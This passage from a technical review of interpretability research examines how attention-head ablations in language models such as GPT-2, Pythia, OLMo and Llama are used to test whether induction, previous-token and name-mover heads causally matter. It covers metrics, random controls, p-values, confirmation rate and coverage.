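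The previous-token connection in the textbook account is real, but it scored 53%, so it explains only about half of what the keys do. Adding equally simple accounts of the queries and values lowered the score to 28%. Letting the other first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens raised that score to 49%, but raised the score for the keys alone only to 56%. The researchers concluded that the keys also use information from further back than the previous token.

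Olsson and colleagues separated a head's effects more coarsely, using what they call pattern-preserving ablation. They recorded all the attention patterns in a normal run, then zeroed a head and forced the later heads to keep their recorded patterns, so only the content those heads read could change. A previous-token head contributes to induction by changing where an induction head attends. That contribution would show up in a full ablation, where the patterns are recalculated, but not in a pattern-preserving one.

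### Where in the code to zero a head

Even the simplest ablation is easy to get wrong. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers, $z_0$ to $z_{11}$. The model joins them into one list of 768 and multiplies it by a single output matrix:

$$\text{attention output} = W_O \begin{bmatrix} z_0 \\ \vdots \\ z_{11} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=0}^{11} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

Setting $z_3$ to zero before the multiplication removes only head 3's term from the sum. The result of the multiplication is also a list of 768 numbers, but each number is a mixture of all 12 heads. Zeroing the fourth block of 64 in the result would therefore remove a twelfth of the entries from every head's contribution and leave most of head 3's in place.

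Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences. Huang gave GPT-2 small a copying task, in which the model sees four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to produce the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads both ways. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again did not overlap.

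The ranking of heads looks normal even with this mistake, so researchers can't detect it from the output. Huang's code therefore tests that only the chosen head's 64 numbers change. Xu zeroes heads at the correct point, before the output matrix. If researchers don't report where they zeroed heads, readers need the code to rule out the error.

### Accuracy, log-probability and logit difference

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model's top prediction is the right answer, so it changes only if the ablation changes the top prediction. Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer, so it also reflects effects too small to change the top prediction.

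Accuracy can miss an ablation's effect when it starts near 0% or 100%, as it did on Huang's two tasks. GPT-2 small got 99.5% on the copying task, where removing a head could lower the model's confidence considerably without changing any answers. On simple addition, the control task, accuracy was 0%, so no ablation could lower it. Log-probability could change on both tasks. It averaged −0.83 on copying, a probability of about 44%, and −7.44 on addition. Xu likewise found ablations in OLMoE and OLMo that shrank the model's margin but left its top answer unchanged.

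In IOI, removing a head can lower the log-probability of "Mary" even if the head does nothing to distinguish "Mary" from "John". For example, suppose a head raises the logits of all names equally because the sentence calls for a name. Removing it lowers the log-probability of "Mary", but the logit difference stays the same because both names' logits fall by the same amount. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for this reason.

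They also advise against using plain probability, because it can hide heads that make the right answer less likely. After they altered the second "John", the model gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03 on average. Such a head could lower that probability by at most 0.03, which was barely enough to count as an effect. Their test missed the negative name-mover 11.10 when they used probability but found it when they used logit difference.

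| Metric | Registers changes that leave the top answer the same | Ignores heads that raise all names equally | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | no | no | insensitive near 0% and 100% |
| Log-probability | yes | no | hardly moves once the answer is near certain |
| Logit difference | yes | yes | also changes if only the wrong answer's logit moves |

Logit difference can still mislead, because an ablation that damages the model in general may bring the two names' logits closer together, just as ablating a name-mover head would. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most where the metrics disagree.

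### Removing heads one at a time or together

The earliest ablation studies removed heads one at a time. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the practice to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little on their own. The model may still need some of those heads. If either of two heads is enough for a task, removing one has no effect, and only removing both shows that the model needs at least one of them. Later heads can also make up for a missing one, which is called self-repair.

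If a model instead needs both heads, removing either is enough to break the behaviour. Single-head results alone therefore can't show what removing the group would do. Xu writes that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the single effects, but the study's own numbers don't fit this well. One of its tasks is to recall which of two people lives in which city. In Pythia 1B, removing any one of the five candidate heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. The sum is at least 65 points, which is impossible because accuracy started at 49% and could rise by at most 51. Removing all five heads raised it by 37 points.

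A group result can also hide heads with opposite effects. On the same task in OLMo 1B, removing the five candidates together lowered accuracy by 27 points. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points for three heads, raised it by 13 for another, and had almost no effect for the fifth. Five heads form only 31 groups, including the single heads, so testing every combination is often practical.

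### Comparing with other heads, prompts and tasks

Removing any five heads may hurt a model, so a matched-random control shows how much of the damage is not specific to the candidates. The researcher ablates the same number of heads, chosen at random from the other heads in the same layers, and repeats this several times. Xu's method paper adds a comparison that removes every head in the candidates' layers. If removing a few candidates does nearly as much damage, they account for most of what the heads in those layers contribute.

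Candidate heads need to be compared with several random draws of heads, because a single draw can be misleading. When Xu removed OLMo's five S-inhibition candidates, accuracy on IOI fell by 32 points. Removing one random draw of heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 5 points, which exaggerated the candidates' importance relative to chance. Over ten draws, removing random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

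The control is weakest in the first layers, where heads do basic processing that everything later depends on. Xu tested the models on continuing ordered lists such as the days of the week. In OLMo, the five candidates were all in layer 0, and removing them lowered the score by 81 points, but removing five other heads from layer 0 lowered it by 58 on average. In Pythia, removing the candidates lowered the score by 38 points, which is unremarkable because the effect of removing randomly drawn heads ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1.

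Xu reports most comparisons as ratios, which become unstable when the random effect is close to zero. Ablating OLMoE's name-mover candidates lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for the random draws, a ratio of 34. Ablating Pythia's S-inhibition candidates lowered it by 33 points, compared with 4.4, a ratio of 7.4. But the Pythia result is farther from the random average when measured in standard deviations of the random draws, at 3.9 compared with 3.4 for OLMoE.

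The number of draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. Huang calculates a p-value, the chance of a result this extreme if the candidates were no different from random heads, as

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

where $B$ is the number of random draws and $k$ is how many of them had at least as large an effect as the candidates. With ten draws, the smallest possible value is 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the candidates beat every draw. That misses the usual threshold of 0.05, which takes at least 19 draws. Trying several screens makes matters worse. If a researcher tests four unrelated sets of heads and none of them is special, the chance that at least one beats all ten of its draws is 32%. A result several standard deviations away is still good evidence, but ten draws say little about how often random heads produce extreme values.

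Huang used 1,000 random draws of five heads. This took little compute because the study had already ablated every head singly and could average those effects for any five heads without running the model again. Huang never removed the five heads together. Comparing a group ablation with random draws requires a new run for each draw.

When heads are picked for their large effects, some will owe their rank to luck on those particular prompts. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and measured them on another 100. The full ranking of heads was nearly the same on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the new prompts, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads from anywhere in the model and 0.051 for random heads from the same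 layers. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind matched the average for the five chosen heads, so $p$ was 0.001 for both.

Ablating a head can do more damage than ablating random heads even if the head isn't specific to one task, so Huang also tested the same five heads on addition. Ablating them lowered log-probability there by about 0.27. The difference between the two tasks was 0.139, compared with 0.011 for random heads ($p = 0.078$). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the difference shrank to 0.056 ($p = 0.274$). In DistilGPT2, however, the same comparison showed a larger effect on copying than on addition, with a difference of 0.492 ($p = 0.001$).

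Addition was not an ideal control, because GPT-2 small can't do it. A lower log-probability on a task the model always fails doesn't mean the model has lost an ability. A better control would be a task that the model does well and that shouldn't need the role.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this comparison on a larger scale, with six tasks and five models. They used two automated methods to find the components that matter for each task, then removed each task's set and tested the model on all six tasks. The sets usually did more damage than random sets of the same size. But with one method, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's set. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. The sets contained many MLPs, and in two of the models almost nothing else, so these figures don't apply directly to heads,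 but they show that a set of components can pass the random control and still fail the unrelated-task control.

Huang's five heads were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. They don't include the model's induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, although the task requires induction. Huang chose heads by their effect and didn't score their attention patterns, so the study shows how to test a candidate but not how often heads with an induction pattern pass the test.

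### Confirmation rate and coverage

Answering that question requires scoring each head's attention pattern and ablating the same head. Suppose a researcher does this for all 144 heads in a model and finds that 10 pass the pattern screen, 12 are causally important, and 6 meet both criteria.

| | Causally important | Not important | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the screen | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Fail the screen | 6 | 128 | 134 |
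| Total | 12 | 132 | 144 |

The confirmation rate is the share of heads passing the screen that turn out to be important, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Coverage is the share of important heads that pass the screen, here 6 of 12, or 50%. Ten heads picked at random would include about 0.8 important ones on average, so the screen does far better than chance.

Coverage can also be measured as a share of the total effect. If the six heads the screen caught had larger effects than the six it missed, coverage might be 80% by effect but 50% by count. Both measures depend on the researcher's threshold for "important", the metric and the prompts. In Zhang and Nanda's test, changing which name they altered shifted two of GPT-2 small's name-movers from one column to the other.

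Many studies start by finding the heads that matter causally. Tigges and colleagues used an automated method to find the circuit for a task in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, then scored only the heads in each circuit for roles such as name-mover. In the invented example, they would have scored the 12 important heads and found that six have the pattern, which gives the coverage. They would not have scored the other 132 heads, so they would have missed the four that also have the pattern. If 40 of those heads had the pattern instead of four, the confirmation rate would drop from 60% to 13%, but their results would be the same.

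Ablating only the heads that pass the screen gives the confirmation rate but not the coverage, because important heads that failed the screen are never tested. To measure the confirmation rate, the heads must also be ablated one at a time, since ablating five candidates together shows only their combined effect.

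## Do heads with the induction and previous-token patterns do the copying in other models?

A head's attention pattern should predict its effect best when the task is copying repeated text. A head with the induction pattern attends to the token the model has to produce next, so it only needs to raise that token's logit. If the pattern predicted the effect poorly even here, we would have little reason to trust it for longer circuits such as IOI.

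### Induction heads in models of up to 40 layers

Olsson and colleagues searched 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and found induction heads at every size above one layer. They define an induction head as one that does both prefix matching and copying, so they scored heads on each. To get the copying score, they ran a model on 25 random tokens, converted each head's output into logits, and measured how much of the total increase in logits went to the token the head attended to. A head scores 1 if it raises only that token's logit and −1 if it raises only the logits of other tokens.

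Heads with high prefix-matching scores usually had positive copying scores too, but the match was far from exact. Three heads in the 40-layer model show how far the two scores can diverge:

| What the head does on other text | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Copies text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Attends to the matching word in another language | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Finds earlier lines that fit the same template | 0.94 | 0.69 |

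The translation head attends to the induction target more than the literal copier does, but its copying score is less than a quarter as high. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output further. In models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads with the induction pattern and a negative copying score. These heads pass a screen based on attention but don't meet the definition of an induction head, much as negative name-movers pass a screen for name-movers.

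These scores describe what a head writes but don't show whether the model's predictions depend on it. To test that, Olsson's team ran more than 50,000 single-head ablations, but only on models of up to six layers. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This improvement depends on copying but also on other uses of earlier text. In small models without MLPs, almost all of it came from the induction heads. For small models with MLPs, the researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because removing a head can also disrupt the MLPs that read its output. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head increased the improvement.

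They did not run ablations on the larger models because it would have taken too much computation. They estimated that the computation grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model ten times as large needs about 21 times as much. For those models, their evidence for induction heads was attention patterns, copying scores and the resemblance to small models.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum reported the first search in public models. He applied the definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onwards. In head 21.20 of GPT-2 XL, nearly every token in a repeated paragraph attended to the token after its earlier copy. Lieberum checked the effect on the logits but did not report removing any heads.

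### Replacing a head's attention with the ideal pattern

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, described a more direct test of the pattern in another comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood's researchers trained two-layer models without MLPs, which usually had one previous-token head and one induction head. They then replaced a head's attention with an idealised version of its pattern, left its OV circuit alone, and compared the model's loss (its average prediction error) with the loss after ablating the head:

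$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ideal}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

For example, if ablation raised the loss from 3.00 to 3.20 and the ideal pattern gave 3.07, the pattern would recover 65% of the difference.

For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65%. Under this rule, the head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, and otherwise to the first token. Letting the head also match on the last two tokens, so that "A B" finds an earlier "A B C", added another 10 percentage points.

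A previous-token score therefore describes nearly everything useful about where these previous-token heads attend. An induction score leaves out about a third of what the induction head's attention contributes, even in a very small model, so a researcher could use it to find the right head and still misjudge how much that head helps.

The test also doesn't show how the induction head finds its target. In a similar two-layer model, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that other first-layer heads contribute alongside the previous-token head. Some attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it. Because a first-layer head reads only the tokens, it writes much the same output in either case. The induction head can then use this altered version of the token in its queries, alongside the original. Removing one of these first-layer heads may impair copying even though the head has neither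 the induction nor the previous-token pattern.

### A causal copying score for every head

Feucht and colleagues tested much larger models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. They measured how much each head contributes to copying a random token, without using its attention pattern. Their token copying score works as follows:

1. Build a clean prompt from a list of random tokens, a short random string $r$, a line break and the list again. The model should now produce $r_1$, the first token of the string.
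2. Build a corrupted prompt by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, so that there is nothing useful to copy.
3. Run the clean prompt and save one head's output at the last token of the repeated list.
4. Run the corrupted prompt with that saved output in the same place, and record how much the probability of $r_1$ rises.

The score averages this rise over many random strings:

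$$\text{token copying} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal R}\Big[P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted, head restored}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big]$$

Like Zhang and Nanda's test, this procedure restores a head instead of removing it. It also covers only the last step of the induction mechanism. A previous-token head acts earlier, at the position of $r_1$ in the first half of the prompt, which the procedure leaves corrupted. Previous-token heads should therefore score close to zero however much the model relies on them.

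The score uses plain probability, which starts near zero here, so it can also miss heads that suppress copying. A head that attends to the right token and lowers its logit would score about the same as a head that does nothing.

As reported earlier, the token copying score and the value-weighted induction score had a correlation of 0.63 in Llama-2-7b. A straight-line prediction from the induction score therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in copying scores (0.63 squared is 0.40). The other 60% could come from differences in what the heads write, limits of the copying score, or a nonlinear relationship. The correlation was statistically significant in all four models, although Feucht and colleagues describe the scatterplots as quite noisy.

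A correlation does not determine the confirmation rate or the coverage. To see why, imagine two models with 1,000 heads each, and treat both the pattern and the causal effect as simply present or absent:

| | Heads with the pattern | Heads that copy | Heads with both | Confirmation rate | Coverage | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 100% | 0.62 |
| Model B | 20 | 50 | 20 | 100% | 40% | 0.62 |

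In model A, most heads that pass the screen don't copy. In model B, all the heads that pass do copy, but the screen misses most of the copying. Both models have nearly the same correlation as Llama-2-7b.

In Llama-2-7b, the 16 heads with the highest token copying scores, a causal measure, also tended to have high induction scores. Like Tigges and colleagues' results, this is evidence about coverage but not the confirmation rate.

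### Heads that copy words instead of tokens

Some heads with a moderate induction score have a different main role. Feucht and colleagues also looked for concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of a word and copy the whole word. They replaced the random string with a name or phrase of several tokens, restored a head's output just before the phrase should begin, and measured how much the probability of the phrase's second token rose one position later. A head that raises the second token's probability this early is probably carrying information about the whole phrase.

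Single heads had small effects. The top head in Llama-2-7b, 14.1, raised that probability by only 0.11 percentage points, about ten times the effect of the next head. Concept and token copying scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models, but each model has a few heads that rank high on both. In Llama-2-7b, head 11.2 is the third-strongest token copier and also attends strongly to the ends of words. Some concept heads have induction scores of up to 0.20, so a screen with a low induction threshold would include them.

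Ablating groups of heads gave stronger evidence that the two roles differ. The researchers gave each model a list of ten words followed by the start of a matching list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. They then replaced the outputs of the top concept heads, or of the same number of top token heads, with their averages over unrelated documents.

| Task in Llama-2-7b | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
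|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little change |
| Copying random tokens | little change | accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

Psychologists call this a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. It is more convincing than a single drop in accuracy because each group of heads serves as a control for the other. If removing any large group of important heads hurt every task, this pattern would not appear.

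Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved much like Llama-2-7b. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating the concept heads also hurt performance on tasks about meaning more than on literal ones, but the results for the token heads were less clear. The researchers repeated the experiment with single-token words, in case the experiment was only separating long words from short ones. The difference between translation and literal copying was weaker but still present.

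With 32 token heads ablated, the models often paraphrased text they would normally have repeated. When asked to repeat a short Python loop, Llama-3-8b wrote an equivalent list comprehension. Llama-2-7b kept the content of a sentence but changed some of the words and the word order.

The choice of text can therefore determine whether ablating an induction head disrupts copying. Removing the token heads breaks copying on random tokens, which the model has to copy literally, but may have almost no effect on English words, which the concept heads can copy instead. A researcher who tested only ordinary words could wrongly conclude that the heads with the induction pattern don't copy.

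### Removing the induction heads in six models

Xu chose which heads to ablate by their attention patterns, whereas Feucht and colleagues used causal scores, so Xu's ablations test the screen more directly. Each of the 2,000 test sequences contains a random pair of tokens, A and B, somewhere in filler text and ends with a second A. The correct next token is B.

In the three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu removed every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50×. The table gives the reported accuracies as correct answers out of 2,000.

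| Model | Heads removed | Correct before | Correct after | Correct after removing random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.4, 7.0, 7.1 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 2.11, 4.12, 12.8 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5.10, 7.0, 9.8, 12.14 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

Results were similar in smaller models. In Pythia 160M, removing two heads lowered accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%. In the GPT-2-sized model, Xu removed six heads, three with the induction pattern and three with the previous-token pattern, and accuracy fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6%, so removing the chosen heads reduced accuracy nearly three times as much.

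Results from Pythia 410M show why the screen has to cover all heads. Xu first removed the six heads that ranked highest on a general measure of specialisation, and accuracy fell by 43%. Removing heads chosen by their strongest and second-strongest patterns lowered accuracy by 77%. Accuracy fell to zero only when Xu removed all 11 heads that pass the induction screen. These included head 11.14, whose strongest pattern is attention to the first token. Removing it alone halved the model's accuracy, so a researcher who excluded all attention sinks would have missed one of the model's most important copying heads.

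Xu concludes that a small induction circuit is causally necessary in every model tested. These include a 51-million-parameter model trained six times, which Xu tested with a different retrieval task and a different way of choosing heads.

### What a 1% baseline can show

The unaltered models get few of these sequences right: OLMo 1B scores 1%, and the other two models in the table score less than 5%. These scores are still well above chance, since guessing among the roughly 10,000 tokens that Xu draws from would give about 0.01%. A fall from 20 correct answers to one on the same 2,000 sequences is also too large to be chance, so the ablations do show that the few successes depend on these heads.

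Xu's sequences end with a single repeated token, which is weak evidence that the next token will repeat too. The task is probably closer to a test of whether a model predicts a repeat after one matching token, so the low accuracy doesn't mean the models are bad at copying. In Huang's copying task, GPT-2 small was almost always right after seeing three repeated words in a row.

When accuracy is this low, small changes elsewhere in the model can affect it a lot, because B has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, and heads unrelated to copying can shift those tokens' scores. In a check with more random draws, Xu lowered the threshold to 10×, which 11 heads in Pythia 1B pass, and removed random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as those 11. One random set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Eight more gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.3%, with an average of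 8%.

Pythia 1B must therefore be able to copy B in at least a third of the sequences. In most of them, other heads apparently keep B from becoming the top prediction. Xu tried several more ablations to find out how but found no consistent mechanism. In the random ablation with the lowest accuracy, removing 11 heads left 13 correct answers out of 2,000, so an accuracy close to zero does not by itself show that the removed heads do the copying.

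The control for OLMoE raises a similar problem. Removing four random heads eliminated 70 of the 96 correct answers, almost three quarters as many as removing the four induction heads did. Xu suggests that the same layers contain many other heads involved in induction. But the control used only one random draw, and in the later check at the 10× threshold, removing random sets of heads raised OLMoE's accuracy on average. More draws at the original threshold would show whether the four heads stand out as clearly as Xu's conclusion requires.

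Xu also tested OLMoE on ordinary text from web pages, at positions where the next token had appeared earlier. This test best addresses the problem of the low baseline. Removing the four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads. It also lowered the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much, a result that doesn't depend on a handful of borderline answers.

### Removing the previous-token heads

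If induction works as Elhage and colleagues described, removing the previous-token heads should stop the copying too. Xu removed the heads with a previous-token selectivity of at least 100×, eight or nine in each of the three larger models. Accuracy on the same task fell to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.3% in OLMoE.

That fits the two-step mechanism, but the evidence is weaker than for the induction heads. Most of the previous-token heads are in layers 0 to 3, where removing random heads can also do serious damage, so the test needs a good control. The paper lists identical control results for this test and the induction test in all three models, although the two tests removed different numbers of heads from different layers. Xu probably reused the earlier controls. If so, nobody knows how much damage removing eight random heads from these layers would do.

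In OLMo and OLMoE, some heads belong to both the induction and previous-token groups, so removing the previous-token heads also removed part of the induction circuit. The effects of the two groups are easier to separate in Pythia 1B, where no head belongs to both. Removing its three induction heads eliminated 94% of its accuracy, and removing its eight previous-token heads eliminated all of it.

Those two figures add up to 194%, so neither is a share of the copying in the ordinary sense. When a task depends on a chain of steps, breaking any one of them can destroy the whole behaviour. A screen for heads that perform one step can therefore seem to find almost all the heads involved while missing every head that performs a different step.

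In the GPT-2-sized model, by contrast, removing any one of the three previous-token heads lowered accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point, from a baseline of about 16%. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by 5 to 10 points. The model may have enough previous-token heads that removing one has little effect, or induction may rely mainly on others. A researcher who tested these three previous-token heads one at a time would probably have dismissed them as unimportant.

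### The heads around the induction heads in GPT-2 small

Wang (2026, not the lead author of the IOI study), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how much copying remains in GPT-2 small when only the heads with the induction role are removed. Each prompt contains 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The "induction gain" measures how much the repetition helps the model. It is the model's average loss on the first 128 tokens minus its average loss on the repeated 128.

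Freezing the outputs of GPT-2 small's five induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of the gain. The other 39.2% remained, so the model could still copy substantially without the heads that researchers would normally call its induction heads.

Wang then removed a larger group, chosen from the model's weights. For each pair of heads in different layers, Wang calculated how well the directions in which the earlier head writes match the directions from which the later head reads:

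$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

$W$ is the earlier head's write matrix, $R$ is the later head's read matrix, and the bars denote a matrix's overall size. Wang kept the 1,051 strongest connections out of 28,512 and used a clustering algorithm to divide the heads into communities. In all ten runs of the algorithm, one community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads and two of the three name-movers. The previous-token head 4.11, which is also part of the IOI circuit, had the strongest connection to the keys of every induction head.

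| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Share of the induction gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The community of 30 heads | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads, same number per layer (median of five draws) | 1.9% |

Ablating the random sets did almost no damage, so the size of the group is unlikely to explain the result, even though thirty heads are about a fifth of the model's total. The 25 extra heads increased the damage by 34 percentage points, although Wang reports that they have almost no effect individually.

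Wang interprets these heads as redundant. They may be backups that take over when the main induction heads are missing, as the backup name-movers do in IOI. Some may instead supply information to the induction heads, but overlap enough that removing any one has little effect. Removing the 25 heads while leaving the five in place would help to separate these explanations, because copying should survive if the 25 are only backups and fail if the induction heads depend on them.

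The community result held in six models, up to Pythia-2.8B. But in the larger ones, a community can include more than half of the heads in a layer. That leaves too few other heads for a good random control within the layer, so Wang also compared the communities with random sets matched only by total size. With groups this large, it is harder to tell which heads do the copying than with the five heads in GPT-2 small.

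### Confirmation rate and coverage for copying

When researchers remove the heads with the strongest induction pattern as a group, copying reliably gets worse. This is good evidence that some of those heads matter, but it doesn't give the confirmation rate. In OLMo 1B, for example, removing heads 2.11 and 4.12 leaves only one correct answer out of 2,000. Removing 12.8, the third head that passed the screen, could then have almost no further effect, so the experiment can't show whether 12.8 copies anything. The direct evidence from single heads is favourable but limited. Xu tested three induction heads separately in the GPT-2-sized model, and all three had clear effects.

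How much of the copying these heads account for depends heavily on the measure. The heads above Xu's threshold account for at least 94% of the accuracy in each of the three larger models, while the five induction heads in GPT-2 small account for 61% of Wang's induction gain. The models and prompts differ, but so do the measures. Accuracy can fall to zero while the repetition still raises the probability of the right token, and only the induction gain includes this remaining effect.

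The attention-pattern screen probably finds a much smaller share of the causally important heads than of their combined effect. For example, the five heads that Huang found most damaging to ablate in GPT-2 small included neither of the model's main induction heads. Three of the five were in layer 0, so they may do general processing. Whether the screen missed them depends on whether a head must be specific to copying to count as causally important.

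Feucht and colleagues come closest to having the data for both rates in large models, because they calculated an attention score and a causal score for every head. With a threshold for each score, someone could count how many heads with the induction pattern copy tokens, and how many token-copying heads have the pattern. The counts would cover only the final copying step, and someone would still have to ablate those heads to find out which ones the model can't do without.

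## Does the induction pattern show which heads matter for few-shot learning?

Induction heads became well known more for a larger claim about few-shot learning than for copying. In few-shot learning, a prompt contains several solved examples of a task and then a new case, and the model has to infer the task from the examples. For instance, after "hot: cold, tall: short, up:", it should produce "down". The model's weights don't change, so researchers call this in-context learning.

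Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. Literal copying can't produce "down", which isn't in the prompt, so they suggested that many induction heads also find an earlier token similar to the current one and promote a token similar to the one that followed it.

Their evidence came largely from watching models train. Induction heads formed in a short window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the gap between the models' loss at the 50th token of a text and their lower loss at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4, then stayed there. They also changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. With this change, one-layer models showed the same improvement, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models showed it earlier.

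For large models, Olsson's team rated this evidence as only medium and correlational. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones, which is different from accuracy on few-shot tasks. A head could pass every test for copying and still contribute nothing to few-shot learning, so showing that it contributes requires ablations on few-shot tasks.

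### Removing the top induction heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran such ablations on Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by induction score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama) with averages over ordinary text. As a control, they ablated random heads from the same layers.

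In their abstract tasks, the model had to label strings as "Foo" or "Bar". In the repetition task, "X H X H" is Foo and "Z E W F" is Bar. In a word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal is Foo, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is Bar. Without examples, accuracy was at chance, about 50%. The table gives accuracy with ten examples.

| Model and task | Unaltered | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
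|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The largest fall from removing the top 1% of heads was 31.6 percentage points, on the repetition task in Llama. This is almost six times the fall from removing random heads, so these ten or so heads clearly matter as a group. But removing the same heads lowered the score on word pairs by only 3 points. Crosbie and Shutova repeated the tests with zero ablation and got similar results.

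They also measured how much of the benefit from examples disappeared on ordinary language tasks when heads were removed. For Llama, ten examples raised accuracy at recognising subjective sentences from 52.6% to 74.7%. Removing the top 1% of heads eliminated 64% of this gain, compared with 12% for random heads. On judging whether film reviews are positive, the reported loss was 113% of the gain, but the examples had added only 2.2 points.

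Removing the top 1% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy on film reviews by 2.1 points when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative". When the labels were "Foo" and "Bar", it lowered accuracy by 23.3 points, from 94.0% to 70.7%, while removing random heads lowered it by 1 point. The second test is more informative because a model can largely judge a review from what it learned in training, but needs the examples to tell whether "Foo" means positive.

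### Blocking only the induction attention

Removing a head removes everything it does, so Crosbie and Shutova tested the attention pattern separately. They kept the heads but blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. For instance, the colon before the missing label can't attend to the labels in the examples, because each of those labels followed a colon.

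In Llama, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3%, nearly as low as removing the heads did. In InternLM2, blocking usually did more damage than removal. For the top 3% of heads, accuracy fell to 61.2% with blocking and 72.5% with removal. This is probably because a blocked head attends to other tokens and writes information from the wrong places, whereas a removed head contributes only an average.

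The test is good evidence that these heads contribute through the tokens they attend to, but it doesn't show that they copy those tokens. A head that uses the example labels to identify the task would also fail if it couldn't attend to them.

### Finding function-vector heads by their effect

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with heads that appear to carry information about the task. They studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7b, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

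A function vector is an internal vector that represents a task, such as "give the opposite". Adding it to a model's calculations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. Function-vector heads are the heads that supply this vector. Researchers find them by their causal effect, with a method that Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples, and average a head's output.
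2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and the examples no longer show the task.
3. Run a shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1.
4. Record how much more probable the right answer becomes.

In symbols, the score for head $a$ on task $t$ is

$$S_{FV}(a,t) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \mid \text{shuffled},\, a := \bar a_t) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled})\big]$$

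where $y$ is the right answer and $\bar a_t$ is the head's average output on the task. The final score averages over many tasks. Like Feucht and colleagues' token copying score, it restores a head instead of removing it.

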